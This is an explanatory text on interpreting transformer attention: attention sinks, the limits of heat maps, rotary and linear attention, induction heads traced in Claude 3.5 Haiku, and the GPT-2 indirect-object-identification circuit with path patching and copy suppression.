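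Plain-language accounts such as Türkoğlu's treat these weights as relevance. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls them "a direct indication" of what a model finds most important, but also urges researchers to be extremely careful when interpreting attention patterns. The heat map correctly shows how a head divided its weight. Reading the weights as importance also assumes that a large weight moves a lot of information and that the vector at each position is only about the word printed there, and both assumptions are often wrong.

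### Attention sinks

In many heads the darkest column is the first one, whatever the text is about. The first token is often a marker that the software puts at the start of every text. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Averaging over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens, they found that more than half the last token's attention often went to the first token in all but the two lowest layers. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B.

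The softmax function makes something like this necessary, because a head's weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text matches its query. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first token as a "dump" location for the unused attention. The first token gets most of the weight by default, but a strong match elsewhere can override it. If a head gives the first token a score of 6 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.80 and the others get about 0.002 each. If one of the others matches the query and scores 8 instead, it gets 0.86, and the first token's weight falls to 0.12.

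The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention never brings it information from other tokens (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). If every text starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is the same in every text, and heads can learn to rely on that vector.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is much shorter than those of other tokens. It still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The score comes from a dot product, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. With a query of length 1, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.9 gives 1.8, while a key of length 10 at a cosine of 0.05 gives only 0.5. The first token's value vector is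 also much shorter than the others, so a head that attends to it copies very little.

### Weight and the size of what is copied

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring both factors together. A head's output is a sum with one term for each position, and the size of each term is

contribution of position j = attention weight × length of the vector copied from j

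where the copied vector is what the head's OV circuit produces at that position. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.05 moves 0.04. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 moves 0.2, five times as much, although the heat map would show the first cell as eight times stronger.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on periods, commas and a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing the weight on the separator hardly affected the model's predictions. The new measure explains this, because it shows that the heads with the largest weights on the separator tended to copy the shortest vectors from it (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator contributed little. BERT also copied shorter vectors from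 common words than from rare ones, though its attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

Barbero and colleagues found the same arrangement in a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open Google model. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start marker's the shortest. The start marker would be the darkest cell in most rows of this head's heat map, although the head does almost nothing in those rows.

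Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector corrects the most obvious error in a heat map, but a long vector can still have little effect. Another long vector may cancel it, or later layers may not use its direction. Only an intervention can show whether the model used what the head copied.

A sink can also matter a lot even if the head copies nothing from it. In the example with 100 unmatched tokens, deleting the first token raises the weight of each of the others from 0.002 to 0.01, so the head copies five times as much from tokens that don't match its query. This is why removing the first few tokens from a model's memory damages its output so badly. Barbero and colleagues found a related effect in Gemma 7B. When they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors if they had removed the start marker.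 They argue that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from blending together, and that larger models and models trained on longer texts should need stronger sinks. Both predictions held in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether the sink is empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews the competing accounts for models that process images as well as text, and cites an analysis in which the sink holds information about the whole input that affects what the model writes. A small value vector in one head doesn't rule this out for other heads or models.

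### A census of 1,024 heads

Most published heat maps show heads picked for their striking patterns. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, instead measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Oskin ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, recorded each head's attention weights at 102,400 positions, and sorted the weights by the location and type of the token that received them.

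About 60% went to sinks. The table shows where the rest went, with similar categories merged.

| Destination | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 60% |
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Function words, commas and newlines further back | 17.3% | 7% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and their neighbors | 5.9% | 2% |
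| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks | 5.8% | 2% |

Only about 7% of the attention therefore connects a word with a meaningful word far back in the text, which is what popular accounts tend to illustrate. The distant function words behave much like sinks. When Oskin used the heads that attend most to these words to predict the next token, the heads helped less than simple rules that ignore attention.

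Most heads performed several of the twelve operations that Oskin defined. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the non-sink attention, and just one head performed a single operation almost exclusively. A label such as "previous-token head" usually describes a head's most visible behavior. Among the heads that read distant content, thirteen, all in layers 15 to 22, reliably attended to an earlier occurrence of the current word whose continuation helped to predict the next one.

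The 60% figure depends on a broad definition of a sink, which includes the start marker, the first 64 positions of each passage, all newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of a passage's attention. Some of the attention to these tokens may have copied something useful. Oskin checked the main interpretation in a few layers by spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the latest 64 tokens. This harmed the model more than switching the head off, as one would expect if the sink protects the model from noise. The rest of the census measures attention weights, not the size of what the heads copied, and it covers one model run on fiction.

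### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had argued about heat maps before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word, in both directions, and kept a vector for each word. A single attention step averaged these vectors, and the network used the average to classify the text, for example as a positive or negative film review.

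Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to the word, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model without the recurrent part.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights in a trained model. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", from "what a waste of time". They found a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random barely changed the prediction either. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible, so neither heat map explains the prediction. The weights did matter in some cases, such as recognizing diabetes from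 a hospital record, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. Such weights are easy to find because an average film review has 179 words and there is only one number to match. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, and concluded that attention is not an explanation when it isn't needed. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

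For a stricter test, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as in the original experiment. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, that model scored 0.753 with the first model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.503 with the imitator's. On film reviews, the scores were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.700. The first model's weights therefore contained some information about which words matter. On another task, classifying types of anemia, the imitator's weights did just as well.

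The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that different heat maps can accompany the same prediction, and warned against treating any of them as the only correct explanation. They defended the weaker claim that a heat map can be informative and offer a plausible explanation. Neither paper showed that attention weights explain why the model made its prediction, which is what Jain and Wallace wanted to know.

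Jain and Wallace also suggested a reason for the mismatch, and it applies to transformers too. A recurrent network's vector at "was" already contains information about the words around it, including "waste". After a transformer's first layer, the vector at every position except the first also contains information about other tokens. The columns of a heat map are labeled with the original tokens, but a head may attend to a comma because of information an earlier layer stored there.

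Later work did not settle the general question, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged it unlikely to be resolved soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied the tasks most favorable to heat maps, where attention agrees with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that even on these tasks, heat maps failed as explanations for improving people's trust in a model and reliance on it.

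Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four language models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% and 24% in the two models for which they give figures. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, possibly got worse in a larger one, and changed in both directions in the fourth, with almost no net effect. Inserting commas at natural boundaries in the text did help at some distances. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they get. The experiment is weak evidence about any particular head, because it changed all heads at once and they verified the increase in attention only over short distances. Switching off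 individual heads, as Rivière and Trott did with heads that attend to disambiguating words, is a better test of whether a pattern in a heat map matters.

### Positions as clock hands

Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 build position into the attention score with rotary encoding, so what a dark cell means depends on the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each key in Mistral-7B has 64 pairs, which Oskin compares to clock hands. The fastest completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million.

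If two hands would point the same way when their tokens are at the same position, then at other distances they contribute to the score in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. For the fastest hand, a token three places back is about half a turn away, giving a cosine of about −1, and a token six places back brings the cosine back to about +1. This hand can distinguish neighboring tokens but is useless for finding something 20,000 tokens back. Over that distance, the slowest hand turns only 1.4 degrees, so its cosine stays very close to 1.

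Distant matches therefore depend mostly on the content of a token's key and hardly at all on its exact position. Oskin moved all distant tokens to the same position, including the digits of a code hidden in the text, and Mistral-7B still retrieved the code in all 7,500 trials. But the match was surprisingly literal, so "relevance" is a misleading word for it. When a question used the same word as the hidden item, the model answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away. When the question only described the item, as "the pet" describes a cat, the model almost never answered correctly at that distance, although it could at 1,000 tokens.

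### Heat maps in the open models of 2026

Developers have changed attention in newer models, mainly to process long texts with less computation. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Only 24 of its 93 layers compute attention weights over tokens.

In those 24 layers, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the heads can attend only to these, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In a text of a million tokens, that leaves at least 99.8% of the last row blank. A cell may be blank because the token matched the query poorly or because the indexer did not select it. The previous version, Kimi K3, used latent attention in these layers instead. Latent attention stores keys and values in compressed form but still gives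 a weight to every earlier token, so its heat maps are complete.

Both versions also have gates, which multiply a head's output by a learned factor that depends on the input. A head can then produce almost nothing without needing a sink. The main evidence for this comes from a 15-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues studied, where gates cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), who recount this result in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not see the effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters. Gates make the first column of the heat map paler, but the map doesn't show the gates themselves. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 2 and its gate is at 0.02, it moves a vector of length only 0.036.

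Other models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, combine global layers with local ones. Local layers often use a sliding window, where each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the heat map is a band along the diagonal. Information from further back can still reach a position by moving part of the way in each of several layers, but no single heat map would show the whole route.

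The other 69 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that has no softmax and computes no attention weights. Each head keeps one matrix as its memory, with 128 rows and 128 columns in Kimi K3 according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update rule, which for a memory W, a key k and a value v is

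W_new = W D + β (v − W D k) kᵀ

The matrix D makes the old memory fade at a different rate for each dimension of the key. W D k is the value that the faded memory would return for the new key. The head subtracts this from the actual value and writes a fraction β of the difference into the memory, so later tokens partly overwrite earlier ones.

A researcher could still use this rule to calculate how much each earlier value contributes to an output, but the contributions would not form an ordinary heat map, because they can be negative and need not add up to one. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the second (0.6, 0.8), nothing fades, and β is 1. A query of (0, 1) then returns 0.8 times the second value minus 0.48 times the first. The first token's key has no overlap with the query, and its value enters the output only because the second token's update subtracted part of it.

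## Repeating a name seen earlier: "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When Anthropic's researchers first traced this prediction, they found only that attention had carried "Sally" from its earlier mention to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this explanation unhelpful because it does not show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another token. A heat map of the attention pattern would not show this either.

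The standard explanation for how models repeat a name is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021 in small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and worked out how they operate from the models' parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer.

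### Two heads in two layers

If every word and punctuation mark in the example is one token, the first "Aunt" is at position 5, "Sally" at 6 and the second "Aunt" at 14. The textbook mechanism then has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and copies "Aunt" into the residual stream. The vector at position 6 now represents the current token, "Sally", and along other directions the token before it, "Aunt".
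2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 14 from the current token, "Aunt", and its keys from the directions that represent each position's previous token. The key at position 6 matches.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the current token at position 6 and raises the score of "Sally" as the next word.

Two heads compose when one uses the other's output. Here the previous-token head changes the keys of the induction head, so it must be in an earlier layer. In the first layer, the key at "Sally" can depend only on the embedding of "Sally" and its position, neither of which indicates that "Aunt" came before. A first-layer head could match the second "Aunt" with the first, but it would then copy "Aunt" instead of "Sally".

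A model with one layer can still use a cruder method, in which a head attends from "Aunt" to any earlier name and copies it. This would complete the text correctly. But if the text began "My friend Rose and I always loved visiting Aunt Sally", the head would also promote "Rose", because nothing at either name shows which one followed "Aunt".

Training experiments support this account. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), one-layer transformers failed a task that requires this kind of matching and copying. In a two-layer model, previous-token heads and induction heads appeared together, just as the model began to solve the task. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key included a learned share of the previous token's key, which builds the first step into the model. This changed when induction heads formed during training, and the point at which the models learned to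 predict better with more context shifted with it.

A model might also predict "Sally" after "Aunt" because the two words often occur together in its training data. To rule this out, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on random tokens that repeat in the same order. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. According to *What Survives the Reset* (2026), "No part of the circuit depends on token meaning." This fairly describes what the test measures, since random tokens provide no meaning to match.

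*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether the later heads depend on the earlier ones. Switching off eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on such sequences from 4.05% to zero, while switching off matched random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but switching off random heads also lowered it, to 1.3%. The results support the dependence, but the starting accuracies are too low to show how reliable the mechanism is.

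Some models may use a different route. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position, 5. The induction head adds one to this position and attends to position 6. The earlier head thus changes the induction head's query, not its keys. This route needs positional information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but models with rotary encoding generally lack.

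### How strong the match has to be

Suppose the match at "Sally" produces an attention score of 4 and every other position scores 0. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6, so in a text with ten positions the attention weight on "Sally" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 9) = 0.86. With 1,000 positions it is 54.6 / (54.6 + 999) = 0.05, and the head copies almost entirely from tokens that don't match.

| Positions in the text | Weight with a score of 4 | Weight with a score of 8 |
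|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

To keep a weight of 0.86 among 1,000 positions, the score would have to rise from 4 to 8.7. Each further tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the required score. A sink raises it further, since the sink's own score is usually well above zero.

A head can produce a higher score by matching more than one token. If each matching token adds 4, a head that compares the last two tokens gives a full match a score of 8. Oskin found signs of this in Mistral-7B. Of 107 heads that clearly favored places where one token matched, 101 favored longer matches at least 1.5 times as strongly. But match length isn't the whole explanation. Oskin also tested a simple rule that picks the earlier occurrence of the current word with the longest matching run of tokens.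 A group of heads that copy from earlier occurrences picked the same one as the rule only about half the time.

Induction also takes up little of a model's attention. In the same census of Mistral-7B, 1.7% of the attention outside the sinks went to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. Another 1.7% went to tokens that Oskin found by applying the same rule to vectors from a middle layer, which can match even when the tokens differ.

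### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out what Haiku's heads match on, Kamath and colleagues developed a method called QK attribution. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the two positions as sums of features. Because the query and the key are linear functions of these vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = (1/√d) × [ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) + bias terms + error terms ]

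Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending position, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it may attend to. The vector qᵢ is the query that feature i would produce alone, and kⱼ is the key that feature j would produce alone. The error terms come from the autoencoders' reconstruction errors. Like the split of next-token scores, this split is exact only if the model's rescaling is held fixed.

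Kamath and colleagues give an example with a longer name, in which Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". At the second "Mary", a feature for "Mary" in the query interacts with a feature for "token after Mary" in the key. Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern.

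| Contribution to the score | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Query: "name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The head makes two separate matches and adds the results, for a total score of 5. If it used a single combined criterion, each cell would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column. With 3 and 2 on the diagonal, the other two cells would have to multiply to 6. Instead, they are near zero. A position that matches on only one criterion still gets a partial score, but softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the addition into multiplication. Before normalization, scores of 3 and 2 become about 20 and 7, and a score of 5 becomes about 148.

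The actual score has many more terms. Some involve the query's bias, which doesn't depend on the current token. In these heads the bias interacts with features for names in general, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at the other positions. A head may attend to "Sue" partly because other features lower the score of a competing word. The method calculates these negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues still had to look for the important ones by hand.

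Separate evidence suggests that feature pairs of this kind predict what heads do. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the parameters of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict which features strongly affect where a given head in the next layer attends. They then removed each feature on a text where it was active. In at least 93% of cases in every layer tested, this changed the head's attention more than removing a comparable feature did. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead used a method that needs no autoencoder, splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

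### What Haiku matches on

For the original "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues first measured how much each head contributed to carrying "Sally" to the second "Aunt". They multiplied each head's attention weight by how strongly its OV circuit turns the "Sally" feature into a feature for saying "Sally". A small set of heads made most of the contribution.

The attention scores of these heads combined two heuristics, one that raises the score of any name and one that raises the score of aunts' and uncles' names. The first could work in a single layer, like the crude head described earlier, but the second depends on information that earlier heads have written at "Sally".

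Kamath and colleagues also traced those earlier heads, which attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and turn an "Aunt" feature into a feature for "last token was Aunt". A textbook previous-token head does this job by attending one place back, whatever the tokens are. In Haiku, though, the attention scores came mainly from features for first names in the query and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", in the key. On this text, at least, the heads' attention depended on the kinds of words as well as their positions.

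To test the account, the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads that contributed most, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Those heads could therefore still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

This is good evidence that "name of an aunt or uncle" is an internal classification in the sense used so far, because later heads depend on it to find the name. But the evidence comes from one text, and the heads were chosen using that same text. A useful test would be to add the feature to another name, such as a friend called Rose, and check whether the model then repeats "Rose". The number of heads also needs careful interpretation, because other heads seem to compensate when the chosen ones stop attending. When the attention of those other heads was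 frozen, fewer than half as many chosen heads were enough.

The category is also broader than the textbook rule. If the text mentioned an Uncle Bob, "Bob" would also count as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other feature pairs would have to distinguish Sally from Bob, perhaps pairs involving "last token was Aunt".

### Matching by rhyme, language and kinship

Olsson and colleagues had already seen induction heads match tokens that were similar but not identical. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head matched up translations of the same sentences in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in the earlier translation that should come next, even when the word order differed. The same head also passed the standard induction test on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads apply the ordinary induction mechanism to more abstract features, but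 could not show this from the parameters of a large model.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used QK attribution to examine one attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem, the head attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after an earlier line ending in "dream". An induction head that matches only identical tokens would have found no match, because "gleam" had not occurred before. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

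The head then copied the line break. Its OV circuit turned "current token is a line break" into "say a line break", just as a literal induction head's would. The rhyme affected only where the head attended. The head helped to predict that the line would end after "gleam", but it did not choose "gleam" as a rhyme for "dream".

Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, the first items of two lists, and kinship terms, so that "aunt" can match "uncle". Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. This makes sense, because a head can match rhymes only after earlier layers have computed how the words sound. Because some heads match loosely, a search based on exact repetition will underestimate how much induction a model does. Luger and colleagues note that their own induction score, which measures attention to literal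 matches in ordinary text, does not track looser matches.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They considered their evidence strong for small models without MLP layers, where they could switch heads off, but mostly correlational for large models. Other kinds of composed heads might form at the same time and account for part of in-context learning, including heads that carry information about a task from examples in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the two-head circuit as sufficient in a small two-layer model but more complex in larger models.

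### Partial matches

A match can also be partial because only some of the preceding tokens agree. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied how induction heads handle this case in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and a simple n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the same few tokens earlier in the text. Previous theory treated induction heads as doing exactly this. But counting only exact matches works badly when the text is short, because most combinations of tokens have occurred rarely or not at all.

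D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a transformer with two attention layers can instead give every earlier position s a weight that grows with the overlap:

weight of position s ∝ exp(β × number of matching tokens before s)

For each possible next token, the model then adds up the weights of the positions where that token occurred. The scale β determines how much an extra match counts. Suppose the current text ends in "Aunt Mary". Earlier it contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and "Queen Mary sailed", along with ten positions that match nothing. With β = 1, "Sue" gets a probability of 0.37, "sailed" gets 0.14, and the other ten positions share the remaining half. With β = 4, "Sue" gets 0.98. As β grows further, the model approaches exact counting.

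A small β helps when exact matches are rare, but a large one is better once the text contains enough of them. In D'Angelo and colleagues' approximate formula for their simplest task, the β that gives the right amount of smoothing rises from about 2.1 with 64 earlier positions to compare to about 4.4 with 1,000. Matching should therefore become sharper as the text grows. The "Aunt Sally" arithmetic also requires this, to keep unmatched tokens from getting most of the attention.

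The start marker offers another way to avoid overconfident counts. If the head always gives it some attention, and its vector represents all tokens equally, the effect is the same as adding a fixed number α to every count:

P(token) = (times it followed this context + α) / (times this context occurred + α × vocabulary size)

Suppose there are five possible tokens and α = 1. If the current context has occurred twice before and the same token followed it both times, that token gets a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, whereas exact counting would give it a probability of 1. In this setting, the attention sink described earlier contributes to the prediction as well as absorbing unused attention.

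D'Angelo and colleagues then trained small transformers on random sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, where only the last two tokens mattered for predicting the next. They found the predicted attention patterns, including in a standard model with an MLP layer. When contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations, the trained models gave more weight to a match on that token than to a match on the token before it. Oskin's result that heads in Mistral-7B favor longer matches is consistent with these findings, but it does not establish that those heads follow the same formula.

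### When the text has more than one aunt

The textbook account does not specify which name a head should copy when "Aunt" has appeared several times, followed by different names. Position matters even in the first step. In "Mr. Jones and Aunt Sally", both "Mr." and "Aunt" are titles before a name, so "Sally" must attend to the nearer one to be marked correctly. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter here but left it for future work, so their feature pairs only partly explain this step.

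*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) studied how models choose between several earlier occurrences of a token. Each text repeated one random token many times, with a different random token after each occurrence, and ended with the repeated token. Averaging over 5,000 such texts removed any preference for particular words. All the models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences, but favored different ones. Mistral-7B favored those that followed later occurrences. Gemma-2-9B favored those in the middle of the text when there were few repetitions and those at the end when there were many.

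Switching off the heads with the highest induction scores weakened this recall more than switching off random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons across four transformers. The median difference in probability was only 0.000035. The test is better evidence of which heads are involved than of how much they matter in ordinary text.

Bajaj and colleagues also tested a two-token cue, such as "Aunt Mary" instead of "Aunt". In their text, one token appeared five times, each time after a different token, with 200 random tokens between occurrences. The text then ended with one of these five pairs. In most cases, all four transformers gave the highest probability to the token that had followed that pair earlier. When the researchers switched off the strongest induction heads, the probability often spread to the tokens that had followed the other pairs.

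## Choosing between two names: "Mary and John"

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An induction head alone can't explain this, because it would copy "the", the word that followed the earlier "to". A head that copies any earlier name wouldn't be enough either, because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. Something in the model has to favor the name that isn't repeated.

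In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and traced how GPT-2 small does it. They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

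Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, so it doesn't show which of them passed the effect on. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which restricts the change to one route. To test whether head A directly affects head B, they did the following:

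1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a comparison sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names, and recorded every head's output.
2. They ran the original again with A's output taken from the comparison sentence and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. They recorded the query, key or value that B would then compute.
3. They ran the original once more, changed only that query, key or value, let everything after B respond, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

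The comparison sentence repeats no name, so a large drop means A gives B information needed for the task. The researchers first used the final prediction in place of B to find the heads that affect it directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back through the model.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The search produced seven classes of head.

| Class | Heads | Where they write | Where they mainly attend |
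|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | First "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies |

The duplicate token heads and the induction heads both detect that "John" is a repeat. The induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as they would in any text. Later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that the name has occurred before, and where, rather than as a prediction of "went".

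The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the final "to", where they change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found that this signal has two parts: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. They separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences.

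| Position information | Name information | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | From an unrelated name | 2.45 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model preferred "John". A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the information is original and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name, so these heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the text. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

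The name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise its score. Wang and colleagues calculated from the parameters what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the heads promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the prediction, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

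### Why removing the main heads changes little

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, including the eight backups, had compensated for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Four of the backups behave much like weak name movers in the intact model. The other four are more varied, and two of them attend equally to both names and copy both.

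McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of it by studying one of the negative name movers, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that appeared earlier in the text, this head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the "Mary and John" sentence it suppresses "Mary" for the same reason, although "Mary" is the correct answer here.

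The head's parameters support this account. When the researchers calculated what the head writes after attending to a single token, that token was among the ten most suppressed for 84.7% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' scores. They measured how much of the head's effect remained as

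share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression kept / change with the head's direct effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%. The term "negative name mover" therefore describes how a more general mechanism behaves on one task. A researcher could not have known this from testing only sentences about Mary and John.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a head can't suppress a prediction that no other head has made. The table uses invented numbers to show how this combines with the backup heads.

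| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 4.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Other heads | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The name movers contributed 4.0, but the total falls by only 0.2, or 5%, because the other heads make up the remaining 3.8. The negative heads account for 1.5 of that 3.8, or 39%, the same share that McDougall and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small.

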